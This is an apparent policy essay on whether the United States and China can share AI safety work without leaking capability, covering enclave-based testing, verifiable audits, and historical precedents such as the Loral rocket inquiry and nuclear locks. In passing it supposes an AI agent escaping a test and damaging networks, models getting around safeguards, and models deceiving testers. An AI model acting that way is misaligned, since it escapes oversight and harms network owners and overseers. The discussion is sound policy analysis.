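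Verifying the understanding on military decisions would reveal far more than agreeing to it did, because an inspector would have to examine the systems commanders use to give orders, which are among any army's best-guarded secrets. A cap on training would be easier to verify, if Trump's "joint guardrails" ever included one, but an inspector could still learn too much in the data centre.

### How to share less

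Engineers have been working on ways to test a model without revealing it. One is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The American company loads its encrypted model, and the Chinese testers load their encrypted questions. The test runs inside the enclave, and only the score comes out. This keeps the weights hidden from the testers and prevents the company from seeing the questions and training its model to pass them. Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes that keep the test data private in this way.

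Even with an enclave, the score itself shows how capable the model is, so the two sides might agree to release only a pass or a fail. Both would also have to trust the chip, and a Chinese tester may well suspect an American chip of having a backdoor. Elicitation is the most awkward limitation, because a tester who cannot experiment with the model will probably not get its best performance and may pass a dangerous model as harmless. A tester who brings his best techniques has to rely on the enclave to keep those secret too.

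In a verifiable audit, a developer tests its own model and supplies evidence that the reported result is accurate. Some versions use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights, and then proves that the model with this fingerprint got the reported score. An outsider can check the proof without having the model, but still needs to know that the developer tested the same model it uses and asked hard enough questions.

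Verification tools can be developed in the open. If both governments publish the code and pay a large reward to anyone who finds a flaw, a backdoor will stay hidden only if every specialist seeking the reward misses it. Each country can then build its own copy from the published code. This works better for software than for chips, because publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it.

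*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspections use outside auditors and privacy-preserving hardware, as under arms-control treaties. An auditor from a third country could visit the data centre and tell Beijing only whether the number of chips was below the limit. The paper also argues for excluding adversaries from joint development altogether because the risk of espionage and theft would be unacceptably high, so its case for inspections does not depend on trusting a rival.

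Researchers can avoid many of these precautions by working with open-weight models and published papers. Both countries already have these, so a joint experiment on an open-weight model exposes no weights or training data that the partner lacks. American and Chinese scientists are used to working this way. Bucknall and colleagues found that American researchers have written AI safety papers with Chinese partners more often than with those from any other foreign country since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. Open models are some months behind the most advanced ones, however, and new kinds of failure tend to appear first in models that companies have not released.

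None of these methods protects the participants themselves. Guest and Williams deliberately leave aside the possibility that attending a dialogue makes someone an easier target for spies. An engineer who knows how his company trains its models could be pressed for that knowledge outside the sessions, even if training is not on the agenda. Governments could send people who know about testing but not about training, though the discussion would be somewhat worse.

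### Whether safety and capability can be separated

These precautions work only if knowledge about safety can be separated from knowledge about capability, and there are good reasons to doubt that it can. A safe model reliably does what its makers want, which is also much of what makes a model useful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful simply by getting more answers right, which is an ordinary improvement in ability. Safety research may also improve capabilities in ways that are impossible to foresee, so negotiators would not know to exclude it. Guest and Williams report that safety research into the inner workings of models seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

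The most serious form of this objection is that safety research could help China put its models to use. An army will not give a fleet of drones to a model that sometimes ignores orders. If American researchers showed their Chinese colleagues how to make a model obey, China's models might score no higher on tests, but the Chinese army could start using systems that it had kept in the laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that a safety advance can make a system more suitable for deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reliability and security concerns about AI agents among the leading obstacles to their adoption, and says that progress on them is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". This is hard to reconcile with its claim that sharing safety research often puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. If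 unreliable agents are holding back a rival's industry, research that makes them reliable would help that industry.

Some methods have smaller side effects than others. Guest and Williams recommend work on "power aversion", which means training a model not to acquire money or influence beyond what its task requires. This may well make the model less capable. They also suggest anomaly detection, which raises an alarm when a model behaves unusually, and research on how AI systems affect one another, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The objection about use still partly applies to these methods, since a general with a good alarm will trust his models sooner. Before sharing a method for preventing misuse, each country should also ask what the other counts as misuse. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a better filter for dangerous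 requests could also make censorship more effective.

The objection is right that almost every safety method has side effects, but that does not mean they are always large. Sheehan imagines a technique that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable" and thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. If "2 percent more capable" means that a developer needs 2 percent less computing power for the same result, the American lead would shrink by four to seven days under the earlier formula. The 25 percent is harder to interpret because there is no agreed unit of safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers report the effects on both safety and capability, which would let others, including negotiators, judge the balance without having to take somebody's word for it.

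The label "safety" may be unreliable. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how companies and researchers present general progress as safety progress, sometimes for publicity and sometimes to win grants. A government could likewise ask for a valuable training method in the name of safety. But the paper also offers a partial answer to this objection. If a safety property closely follows general ability, it will probably improve anyway as models become more capable, so China would get it without American help and the United States has little reason to share the method. Joint work is most worthwhile on safety properties that do not improve with general ability, and that work is also less likely to make models more capable overall.

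Much of safety does not depend on new knowledge. According to the Singapore document, developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods but lacked a reason to use them. Talks that persuaded Chinese companies to adopt a published precaution would make their models safer without revealing any secrets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent AI, so every state has a reason to spread methods that prevent it. This is a good reason to want China to have such a method, but sharing one might still give away more than the method itself.

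Complicated safety methods may be the hardest to share without revealing other knowledge. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technologies required the two sides to work together more closely, so each risked exposing more. A rule that an AI agent must ask a person before it sends money takes a minute to explain. Teaching another laboratory to train a model that does not deceive its testers would probably require shared code, experiments on a real model and weeks of conversation between engineers. Engineers who work together that closely also pick up skills that nobody meant to teach.

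## Earlier cases of rivals sharing technology

Ding's finding that complicated technology draws rivals into closer and riskier work comes from nuclear history, which both sides of the AI argument cite. Opponents of sharing point to the 1990s, when American satellite makers and weapons laboratories worked with Chinese engineers and a congressional committee concluded that China's armed forces had benefited. Supporters point to the Cold War, when Americans told the Soviet Union about a way to stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without orders.

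### Rocket failures and the Cox report

On 15 February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a communications satellite made by the American company Space Systems/Loral tilted as it lifted off near Xichang. It flew into a hillside village and exploded with the force of about 20 tons of TNT, according to *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2019). Another American satellite maker, Hughes, had lost satellites on Chinese rockets in 1992 and 1995.

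American companies were using Chinese rockets because their own country had too few. The US government had stopped ordering ordinary rockets because it expected the space shuttle to replace them, and an American launch came to cost two to four times as much as a Chinese or Russian one. A satellite and its launch cost about $250 million, plus some $50 million for insurance, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a critical assessment from Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). With so much money at stake, the satellites' owners and insurers wanted to know why the rockets had failed.

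Hughes gave Chinese engineers information about how air pressure had shaken the nose cone that protects the satellite during launch. China denied that its rocket was to blame, but changed the nose cone after a second, similar failure. In the Loral case, Chinese engineers traced the crash to a fault in the guidance system, but some of the data from the rocket did not fit their explanation. The insurer asked for an independent review, which a Loral employee chaired. The reviewers correctly suspected a different fault in the same device. They faxed their draft to the Chinese participants before Loral had asked the American government for permission, and Loral itself reported the mistake.

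The Americans shared a diagnosis but no hardware. The diagnosis mattered because a rocket that launches satellites has much in common with one that carries warheads. A House select committee led by the Republican Christopher Cox concluded that China could use both corrections to make its missiles more reliable.

Johnston and colleagues disputed this. Missiles are unlikely to need such an elaborate nose cone, as the committee had noted. The guidance correction would probably be of little use on a mobile missile, which works under different conditions. They found no evidence that any Chinese missile had improved as a result, and thought it unclear whether Chinese engineers would have found the faults by themselves.

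However, the Stanford scholars had read only the declassified version of the Cox report. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, notes that the committee approved its report unanimously and that at least three classified studies reportedly found harm to national security. It also notes that China later reported 28 successful launches in a row. If one launch in ten had still been failing, the chance of such a streak would have been only about 5 percent. Chinese rockets almost certainly became more reliable, but the streak does not show how much of the improvement was due to Americans.

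The United States also gained something. Lewis Franklin, who wrote the Stanford chapter on missiles, argues in a Los Angeles Times opinion column, *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was*, that better Chinese rockets were not bad for America because they mostly carried American-built satellites. Chinese rockets launched eight of these satellites between 1990 and 1998, and American makers came to dominate the Asian market.

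The companies said they had never hidden their help. Government supervision had also been lax, since the export licences for three of the satellites did not require a Defense Department monitor to be present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets*. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, for $32 million in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service. The settlements dealt with breaches of the export rules and did not establish how much the help had improved China's missiles.

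China may have gained more from learning how to investigate a failure than from either correction. Export licences do not list this skill, but engineers can apply it to everything they build afterwards. Johnston and colleagues, who otherwise defend the companies, concede that Western engineers had shown the Chinese how to conduct a rigorous and honest investigation, and that this example might help them design later rockets and missiles.

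### The nuclear laboratories

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is the fullest account of the laboratory exchanges. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He helped start the exchanges and still defends them, so he is well informed but not neutral.

Chinese physicists began touring American laboratories in the 1970s, and in 1988 a group that included Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos. Americans learned a good deal from their own visits to China. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, walked through the tunnels of China's test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s and took home pieces of rock, which helped his colleagues interpret the tremors from Chinese tests. Five Americans went there in 1990, and their hosts knew that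 three of them worked in intelligence analysis.

A formal programme on much safer subjects followed in 1994. American and Chinese scientists discussed how to guard and count nuclear material, control exports and check compliance with treaties. Officials from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies approved every topic in advance, and counterintelligence officers watched throughout. According to Johnston and colleagues, only two people at each of three American laboratories ran the programme, and nothing they discussed came close to helping China build weapons. The programme's main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of how to protect nuclear material from theft.

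The Cox committee meanwhile widened its inquiry from rockets to nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. A second official panel, under Admiral David Jeremiah, agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, and that these had probably sped up its work by showing it which paths to follow. But the panel thought China had used the secrets to inform its own designs rather than copy American warheads. It found no sign that they had yet affected the weapons China had deployed.

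Neither finding shows that the exchanges leaked secrets. The Jeremiah panel could not tell how much China had learned from spies, conferences and publications, or its own research, and it advised the government not to end scientific contacts. The committee recommended, according to the list published by the Arms Control Association, that five inspectors general examine the risks of scientific exchange. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky complained that the committee had never weighed the benefits against the risks. He had a point, but he had spent decades building contacts with Chinese physicists.

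Security at the laboratories was poor. A presidential advisory panel under the former senator Warren Rudman found in 1999 that the Energy Department had a dismal record of resisting security measures. At Los Alamos, the scientist Wen Ho Lee had moved large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer. Prosecutors kept him in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him, though Hecker considers his violations egregious.

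China ended the exchanges in 1999. When American officials tried to revive them a few years later, the general in charge of China's nuclear weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The weapons laboratories never resumed their programme, although American laboratories kept working with Chinese civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they helped to better protect radioactive material at 11 facilities. That official work has since lapsed too. NTI (2026), an American foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that rivalry derailed it. The foundation held unofficial talks with Chinese experts near Beijing in July 2026 to maintain some contact.

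With the break, the United States lost one of its few views into China's weapons programme, but China still had a partner in Russia. Russian weapons scientists had been working with their Chinese counterparts since the early 1990s, more on the science behind weapons than on safety, and were still doing so in 2020.

Hecker thinks Chinese scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories attracted talented people and organised research, and that most Americans misunderstand this. Information about a design, he writes, "has a short half-life, whereas learning the 'how' could last forever". China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, with large scientific facilities, computer simulation and its own graduate school. He offers this as evidence that China did not simply steal its way to success. But an opponent of cooperation could quote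 the same passage, because it implies that China learned its most lasting lessons from ordinary visits that revealed no secrets.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents the soldiers holding it from using it until someone higher up sends them a code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech. American officials hoped that Moscow would notice and install locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted.

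The Americans disclosed that the locks existed, what they were for and roughly how they worked, but kept the circuits and codes secret. Soviet engineers didn't need those details, because they could build their own version once they knew it was worth building. Soviet leaders had always kept their weapons under tight central control, though, and might well have come up with locks without being told.

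During Agnew's visit, the Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with locks, and he passed the request on to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought them very short-sighted. Their legal argument was also questionable, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear power, and China had tested one in 1964. Hecker and his colleagues guessed in 1994 that China might have got help with locks from Russia instead.

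The legal argument was stronger against sharing with Pakistan, which first tested a bomb in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States paid for training and equipment to protect Pakistan's arsenal but, according to press reports in 2007, decided not to share its locks. Pakistani officials were also worried, mainly that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon. A country can accept a rival's idea more easily than a rival's device, because it can build its own version and know what is in it.

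Even a lock has some use beyond safety, because a general who knows that his officers cannot fire without a code can give weapons to more units and keep them closer to the front. The United States accepted this side effect because the Soviet Union already had thousands of weapons in the field. The objection that safety research helps an army use its AI raises the same problem on a larger scale.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on this history to suggest that the United States may again want, in its own interest, to make a competitor safer, but must take care not to improve the competitor's AI. It therefore considers procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents a safer subject than technical work. This advice fits the Soviet case less well than it seems to, because a lock is a technical device. The lock was safe to describe because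 the description revealed little else.

Hecker and his colleagues suspected that an accidental explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in a Chinese warhead, so he proposed including weapons safety in the exchanges. During a visit in October 1994, Chinese scientists told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their warheads safer. China did test a less sensitive explosive in July 1996. But the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang has since found that the test China conducted during the week of the 1994 visit demonstrated the principles of an advanced warhead, which later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile. The same series of tests made Chinese weapons safer, smaller and lighter, so American advice on warhead safety would very likely have helped with more than safety.

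### Test explosions and spacecraft

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty stayed unratified for 16 years, largely because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to catch a violation.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists could calculate the strength of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. This measurement didn't reveal how to make the bomb, but equipment that close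 might also pick up signals that reveal something about its design, so the two sides had to agree on safeguards.

The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Some seismologists had argued all along that instruments far from the test site were accurate enough, and doubted that the cable was necessary. If they were right, the experiment removed a political obstacle more than a technical one. The two countries' weapons scientists also met through the experiment, which helped when Russia's laboratories ran out of money after 1991 and American laboratories began helping to protect the nuclear material there.

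In space, the United States and the Soviet Union found it fairly easy to separate what they had to share from what they wanted to keep. Before an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft docked in July 1975, engineers had to agree on the docking mechanism, the cabin air and the radio signals, but neither side had to explain its engines. American critics still complained that the Soviets would learn more than they shared.

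Russia joined the International Space Station project in 1993. The Clinton administration wanted Russian experience with long stays in orbit, and wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. The United States came to depend on Russia more than it had planned. After the last shuttle flight in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets until 2020, and by the end a seat cost more than $80 million. The two countries kept running the station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, since neither could easily operate it alone.

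### What the controversies left in law

Before the Cox committee had finished, Congress responded to the rocket affair by moving the licensing of satellite exports from the Commerce Department, which promotes trade, back to the State Department, which treats such exports as arms sales. The change took effect in March 1999. Johnston and colleagues reported that December that nobody could predict how long a licence would take and that some foreign customers no longer wanted American satellites. The rules restricted allies as much as China. Universities had to register as munitions contractors before they could hold preliminary talks with foreign colleagues about a research satellite.

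European companies built satellites without American parts so they could launch them on Chinese rockets. American satellite makers lost part of the world market over the next decade and blamed the rules, although the collapse in telecommunications spending after 2000 hurt them too. Congress agreed to loosen the rules in 2012, and two years later most commercial satellites were moved back to the Commerce Department's list, but the ban on sending them to China stayed in place.

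The Wolf Amendment of 2011, named after the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, bars NASA from spending money to work directly with China or Chinese companies. NASA can get an exception if it certifies to Congress that the work will not pass on technology or data that matter to American security. Congress has kept renewing the ban in its annual spending law. NASA still exchanged orbital data with China in 2021 so that their spacecraft around Mars would not collide. China finished its own space station in 2022 despite the ban.

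A less famous rule would affect AI researchers more directly. Under American export law, telling a foreign national about controlled technology counts as an export to his country, even if the conversation happens in California. The rule exempts permanent residents, published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish. An American could discuss a published safety test with a visitor from Beijing, but would need a licence to explain the controlled parts of making an advanced chip. Most methods for training AI models are not on the control lists. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced it would withdraw that control.

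The United States and China first signed a general agreement on scientific cooperation in January 1979. In December 2024 they extended it for five years, until August 2029, but limited it to basic research. The State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which in American usage include AI. So the agreement doesn't support joint research on AI safety, but it doesn't forbid it either.

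Some members of Congress want to forbid joint AI research with China. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would bar Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. That September the House passed a version of the annual defence bill with a broader measure that would have cut off federal science funding to researchers who work with institutions tied to China and other adversaries. Congress dropped the measure from the final text in December. At the end of 2025 the United States had no general ban on AI research with Chinese scientists, and a university could still arrange a joint safety project if it used only open methods and avoided sanctioned partners.

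### What separates the cases

The cases differ mainly in how simple the shared technology was, whether the recipient could use it for anything besides safety, and whether both sides feared the same accident.

| Case | How simple was it? | Could the recipient use it for something else? | Did both sides fear the same accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket investigations | A short diagnosis, but engineers had to work together to reach it | Yes, on missiles | Only in part: both wanted satellites to reach orbit, but Americans did not want better Chinese missiles |
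| Laboratory exchanges | Fairly simple equipment and procedures | Hardly, but visitors also learned how to run a laboratory | Yes, the theft of nuclear material |
| Nuclear locks | An idea that fits in a sentence | Slightly, to spread weapons more widely | Yes, a launch without orders |
| Test measurements | One number from each explosion | Hardly | No, they feared cheating |
| Docking in orbit | An agreed connection between two craft | Hardly | Yes, with both crews at risk |

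The rocket investigations are the most relevant warning for AI. Suppose a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and damaged American networks, and American engineers helped to find out why. They would be doing what Loral did, and the fix might make every later Chinese agent more reliable. The fix would also spread faster than a rocket repair, because a company can retrain a model without building anything. An incident channel avoids giving this help as long as officials only report what happened and each side finds the cause itself.

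The laboratory exchanges cast some doubt on the idea that talking about organisation is harmless. Discussing who tests a model and who can delay its release would give away no technique, but organisation was what China's weapons scientists most wanted to learn about. China's AI companies have less to learn about it than its physicists had in 1980, since many Chinese researchers have studied or worked in America. But the fact that technical secrets don't stay secret for long is less reassuring in AI. A few months' advantage in designing a warhead hardly matters because a nuclear arsenal lasts for decades, whereas America's entire lead in AI is a few months.

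Supporters of joint safety work would most like to repeat the example of the nuclear lock, but AI has few safety methods like it. A rule that an agent must ask a person before it sends money comes close. But unlike a bomb, a capable model might get around its safeguards, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent this that could be explained in one speech. Washington and Moscow also agreed on what they feared, whereas Trump was still calling the warnings about AI a hoax two months before he spoke of joint guardrails.

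Space cooperation worked because engineers could agree on how their spacecraft would connect without sharing the rest of their designs. A shared format for safety tests would do something similar for AI. The United States and China could go further and test each other's models with their own instruments, as American and Soviet scientists did with nuclear explosions in Nevada and Semipalatinsk during the Joint Verification Experiment. But there is no unit for what a model can do, as the kiloton is for explosive yield. The nuclear scientists brought back a measurement, while AI testers, who depend on elicitation, might also learn ways to improve their own country's models.

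## Why China is cautious too

American and Chinese testers could examine each other's models only if both Beijing and Washington agreed. Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on AI, and they accepted the dialogue and the incident channel. But they would rather write the rules at the United Nations than with Washington alone, and they reject American calls to slow development. They also restrict what Chinese engineers and companies can take abroad.

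### What Beijing says in public

During his September visit to Washington, Xi said that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to develop the technology "for good" and keep it "under human control", according to Business Today. In Shenzhen, he repeated the point about human control. These statements commit China to little, since he did not say which systems he meant or who would check them.

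The most detailed official text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published these recommendations on 14 September under the guidance of the internet regulator. One sentence gives development and safety equal weight and then calls development the "first priority". But the preface also raises a concern close to Amodei's, warning that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people need to watch whether it will exceed their ability to predict and control it.

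One appendix sets rules for AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, compares the rules to how a company manages staff. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and its owner withdraws its credentials when taking it out of service. American developers could discuss rules like these without revealing how they train their models.

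However, the Chinese list of dangers is much longer than the American one. OhmyNews reports that it includes threats to ideological security and, in one clause, supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls. If so, Chinese officials can raise American chip controls as a risk in a dialogue about AI safety, while American officials regard chips as a separate subject.

Beijing also objects to how Americans talk about China. On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, about Amodei's call for a slowdown and his claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. Guo warned against "spreading threat narratives", as translated in Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. Bloomberg's translation, in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, is "fearmongering", which makes him sound as dismissive of AI's dangers as Trump.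 Global Times' wording is closer to the Chinese, and Guo was most likely objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat. The next day he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

Guo added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said in June that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). China has practical reasons to prefer the United Nations to two-way talks, where it would face only the United States, which is ahead. At the United Nations it can find many allies among countries that want access to AI and have no frontier developers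 of their own. Global Times' *Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation* reports that more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on helping others build up their AI abilities.

China has also founded its own AI organisation. Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit in November 2025, saying it could make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* describes its work as coordinating development strategies, rules and technical standards. Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries the next day. The ministry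 did not mention testing or inspecting frontier models, so the organisation looks more like a way to spread Chinese technology and standards than a safety regulator.

### No direct answer about secrets

Beijing does not seem to have answered Trump's remark about secrets directly. An article from the Chinese news site Guancha, which ifeng.com (凤凰网) republished the next day, called the remark groundless speculation. The foreign ministry statement at the end of the article repeats what Guo said on 15 September, two weeks before Trump spoke.

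China came closest to an official reply on 28 September, after Trump had refused to "integrate" but before he mentioned secrets. A foreign reporter asked whether a dialogue limited to safety and warnings was closer to the American approach than to the broad international rules China had always wanted. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel but said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. He did not dispute the reporter's description. China had accepted a narrower arrangement than it preferred, which suggests that it sees some value in talking to Washington.

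Chinese officials have answered the related charge of theft. When American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, Mao said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*. In October the commerce ministry rejected American claims about stolen trade secrets and threatened countermeasures, the Bulgarian site Pogled.info reports. Even if these denials about the past are true, a joint training run could still teach Chinese engineers something new.

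### What China keeps to itself

Beijing acts on its own version of Trump's argument. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal details of China's progress, or that American authorities might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. The report relied on unnamed sources and the advice was informal, so it is hard to know how many people it affected or whether it still applies.

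In August 2020, while Trump was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, two Chinese ministries updated their public list of restricted exports. They added technology that uses people's data to recommend content to them, so ByteDance would need a licence to transfer TikTok's algorithm to a foreign buyer. In 2025 Chinese officials accepted a framework for a deal under which ByteDance could license the algorithm. The ministries wrote the 2020 entry with apps like TikTok in mind, and it is less clear how far it covers methods for training a frontier model.

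Beijing also stopped Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent created by Chinese engineers, even though the company had already moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed to the purchase at the end of 2025, and China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026. Beijing had blocked the deal by May, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, which does not name the company.

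These restrictions show that officials in Beijing also expect knowledge to spread through close contact, and that they think China has knowledge worth protecting. They may also want AI companies to pay taxes and hire engineers in China, which would be a reason to block some foreign takeovers even if the buyer had nothing to learn.

Limits on travel could matter more for joint safety research than limits on exports. A Chinese engineer can discuss a published test by video but might need official approval to spend several months on a project in San Francisco. Meeting in a third country may be easier, and employees of Alibaba and Huawei have already contributed to the Singapore document.

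### Whether safety talks would keep China in second place

Many Chinese commentators suspect that Americans want to discuss safety to preserve their lead in AI, and Amodei's proposal for a slowdown gave them good evidence. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI"放缓论"倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* reports that he made a slowdown by the United States and its allies conditional on widening their lead over China. He wanted to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, and prevent distillation. He thought these measures could considerably increase the American lead within three to five years. He also proposed safety talks with China. Global Times called the plan a "Cold War script".

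Sun Chenghao, who studies security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more measured. He told Lianhe Zaobao that security and intellectual property can be legitimate reasons for such measures, but that the measures become competition policy once people judge them by whether they delay Chinese AI. He thinks the cooperation Americans have in mind is lopsided, but says the two countries need at least minimal cooperation. He suggests starting with limited dangers that neither side wants and both can check.

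The suspicion is better founded for some proposals than for others. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries agree to develop AI at half their normal speed. The gap in ability stays the same, but China now needs twelve months to cover it. If chip controls meanwhile reduce China to 40 percent of normal speed, the gap grows. After a year the United States has done six months' worth of normal work and China 4.8, so China is 7.2 months' work behind and needs 18 months to reach the level the United States has by then.

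A full stop at an agreed level would have the opposite effect. China could catch up while American companies waited, though chip controls might delay it, so Washington has more reason than Beijing to fear this proposal.

The terms of a limit on AI capability would matter to China as much as the level at which it was set. An agreement could let companies keep their existing models but forbid anyone to build new ones as powerful. That would give the United States a permanent privilege, like the one the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the early nuclear powers. China is one of those powers, but under this agreement it would be among the countries denied the privilege.

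Neither an incident channel nor a rule that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons would slow China's AI development. Every Chinese laboratory could still train its next model after a warning about an escaped agent. An exchange of testing practice would not slow China down either, unless Washington made its own tests a condition for selling AI abroad. Bessent gave Beijing some reason to worry about that in May, when he spoke of putting American values into guardrails and taking them to the rest of the world.

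Inspections are harder for China to accept. Inspectors counting chips in Chinese data centres might find American ones obtained despite the export controls, and learn how well Huawei's chips were replacing them. Washington could use both facts to tighten the controls. China might therefore ask for easier access to chips before admitting inspectors. Trump said in November that his government was discussing chip sales with China but wanted to sell only older models, according to the Hong Kong financial site etnet.

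So the suspicion gives Beijing good reason to reject a slowdown that leaves the chip controls in place, but little reason to avoid talks about accidents, since staying away would not get China more chips. Etnet reports that in November Guo called the latest restrictions economic coercion and said they violated what the two countries had agreed. Xi still met Trump that same week and asked for closer coordination on AI risks.

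China has not joined the American calls for a slowdown. Mint reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for one, and that the government sees AI as a source of economic growth and national power. Trump claimed in September that Xi had agreed to leave everything as it was. The Ukrainian outlet Babel, citing Reuters, reports that Xi had probably argued for more active regulation. Both accounts can be partly true, because a government can want stricter rules for AI without wanting slower development.

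### Why Chinese companies give models away

Although Beijing is protective of Chinese knowledge, Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, mainly for commercial reasons. A German manufacturer may not want to send its designs to a server in China, but with open weights it can run a Chinese model on its own computers. Running the model there uses the manufacturer's chips, which helps a developer that has too few. Free models also help Alibaba attract customers for the computing power it rents out.

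Secrecy is also worth less to a company that is behind. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection and that a company's lasting advantage is its team. Publishing also helps him recruit, because good engineers like others to see their work. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, rivals came under pressure to publish their models too. Baidu, whose founder had long defended closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 that June.

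The Chinese state encourages companies to release their models openly, and Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in crediting the government, attributes the releases to government planning. Commercial motives explain most of them, however, and those motives could change. Some Chinese companies now hold back some of their strongest models, which may be an early sign that openness becomes less attractive as a developer approaches the frontier.

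For now, these releases carry knowledge as well as finished models to the United States. One example is group relative policy optimisation, a training method that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward r. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

score = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

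The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the correct ones. An older method needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. DeepSeek's method saves computing power by doing without that second model. Nvidia used DeepSeek's method in 2025 to train its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model.

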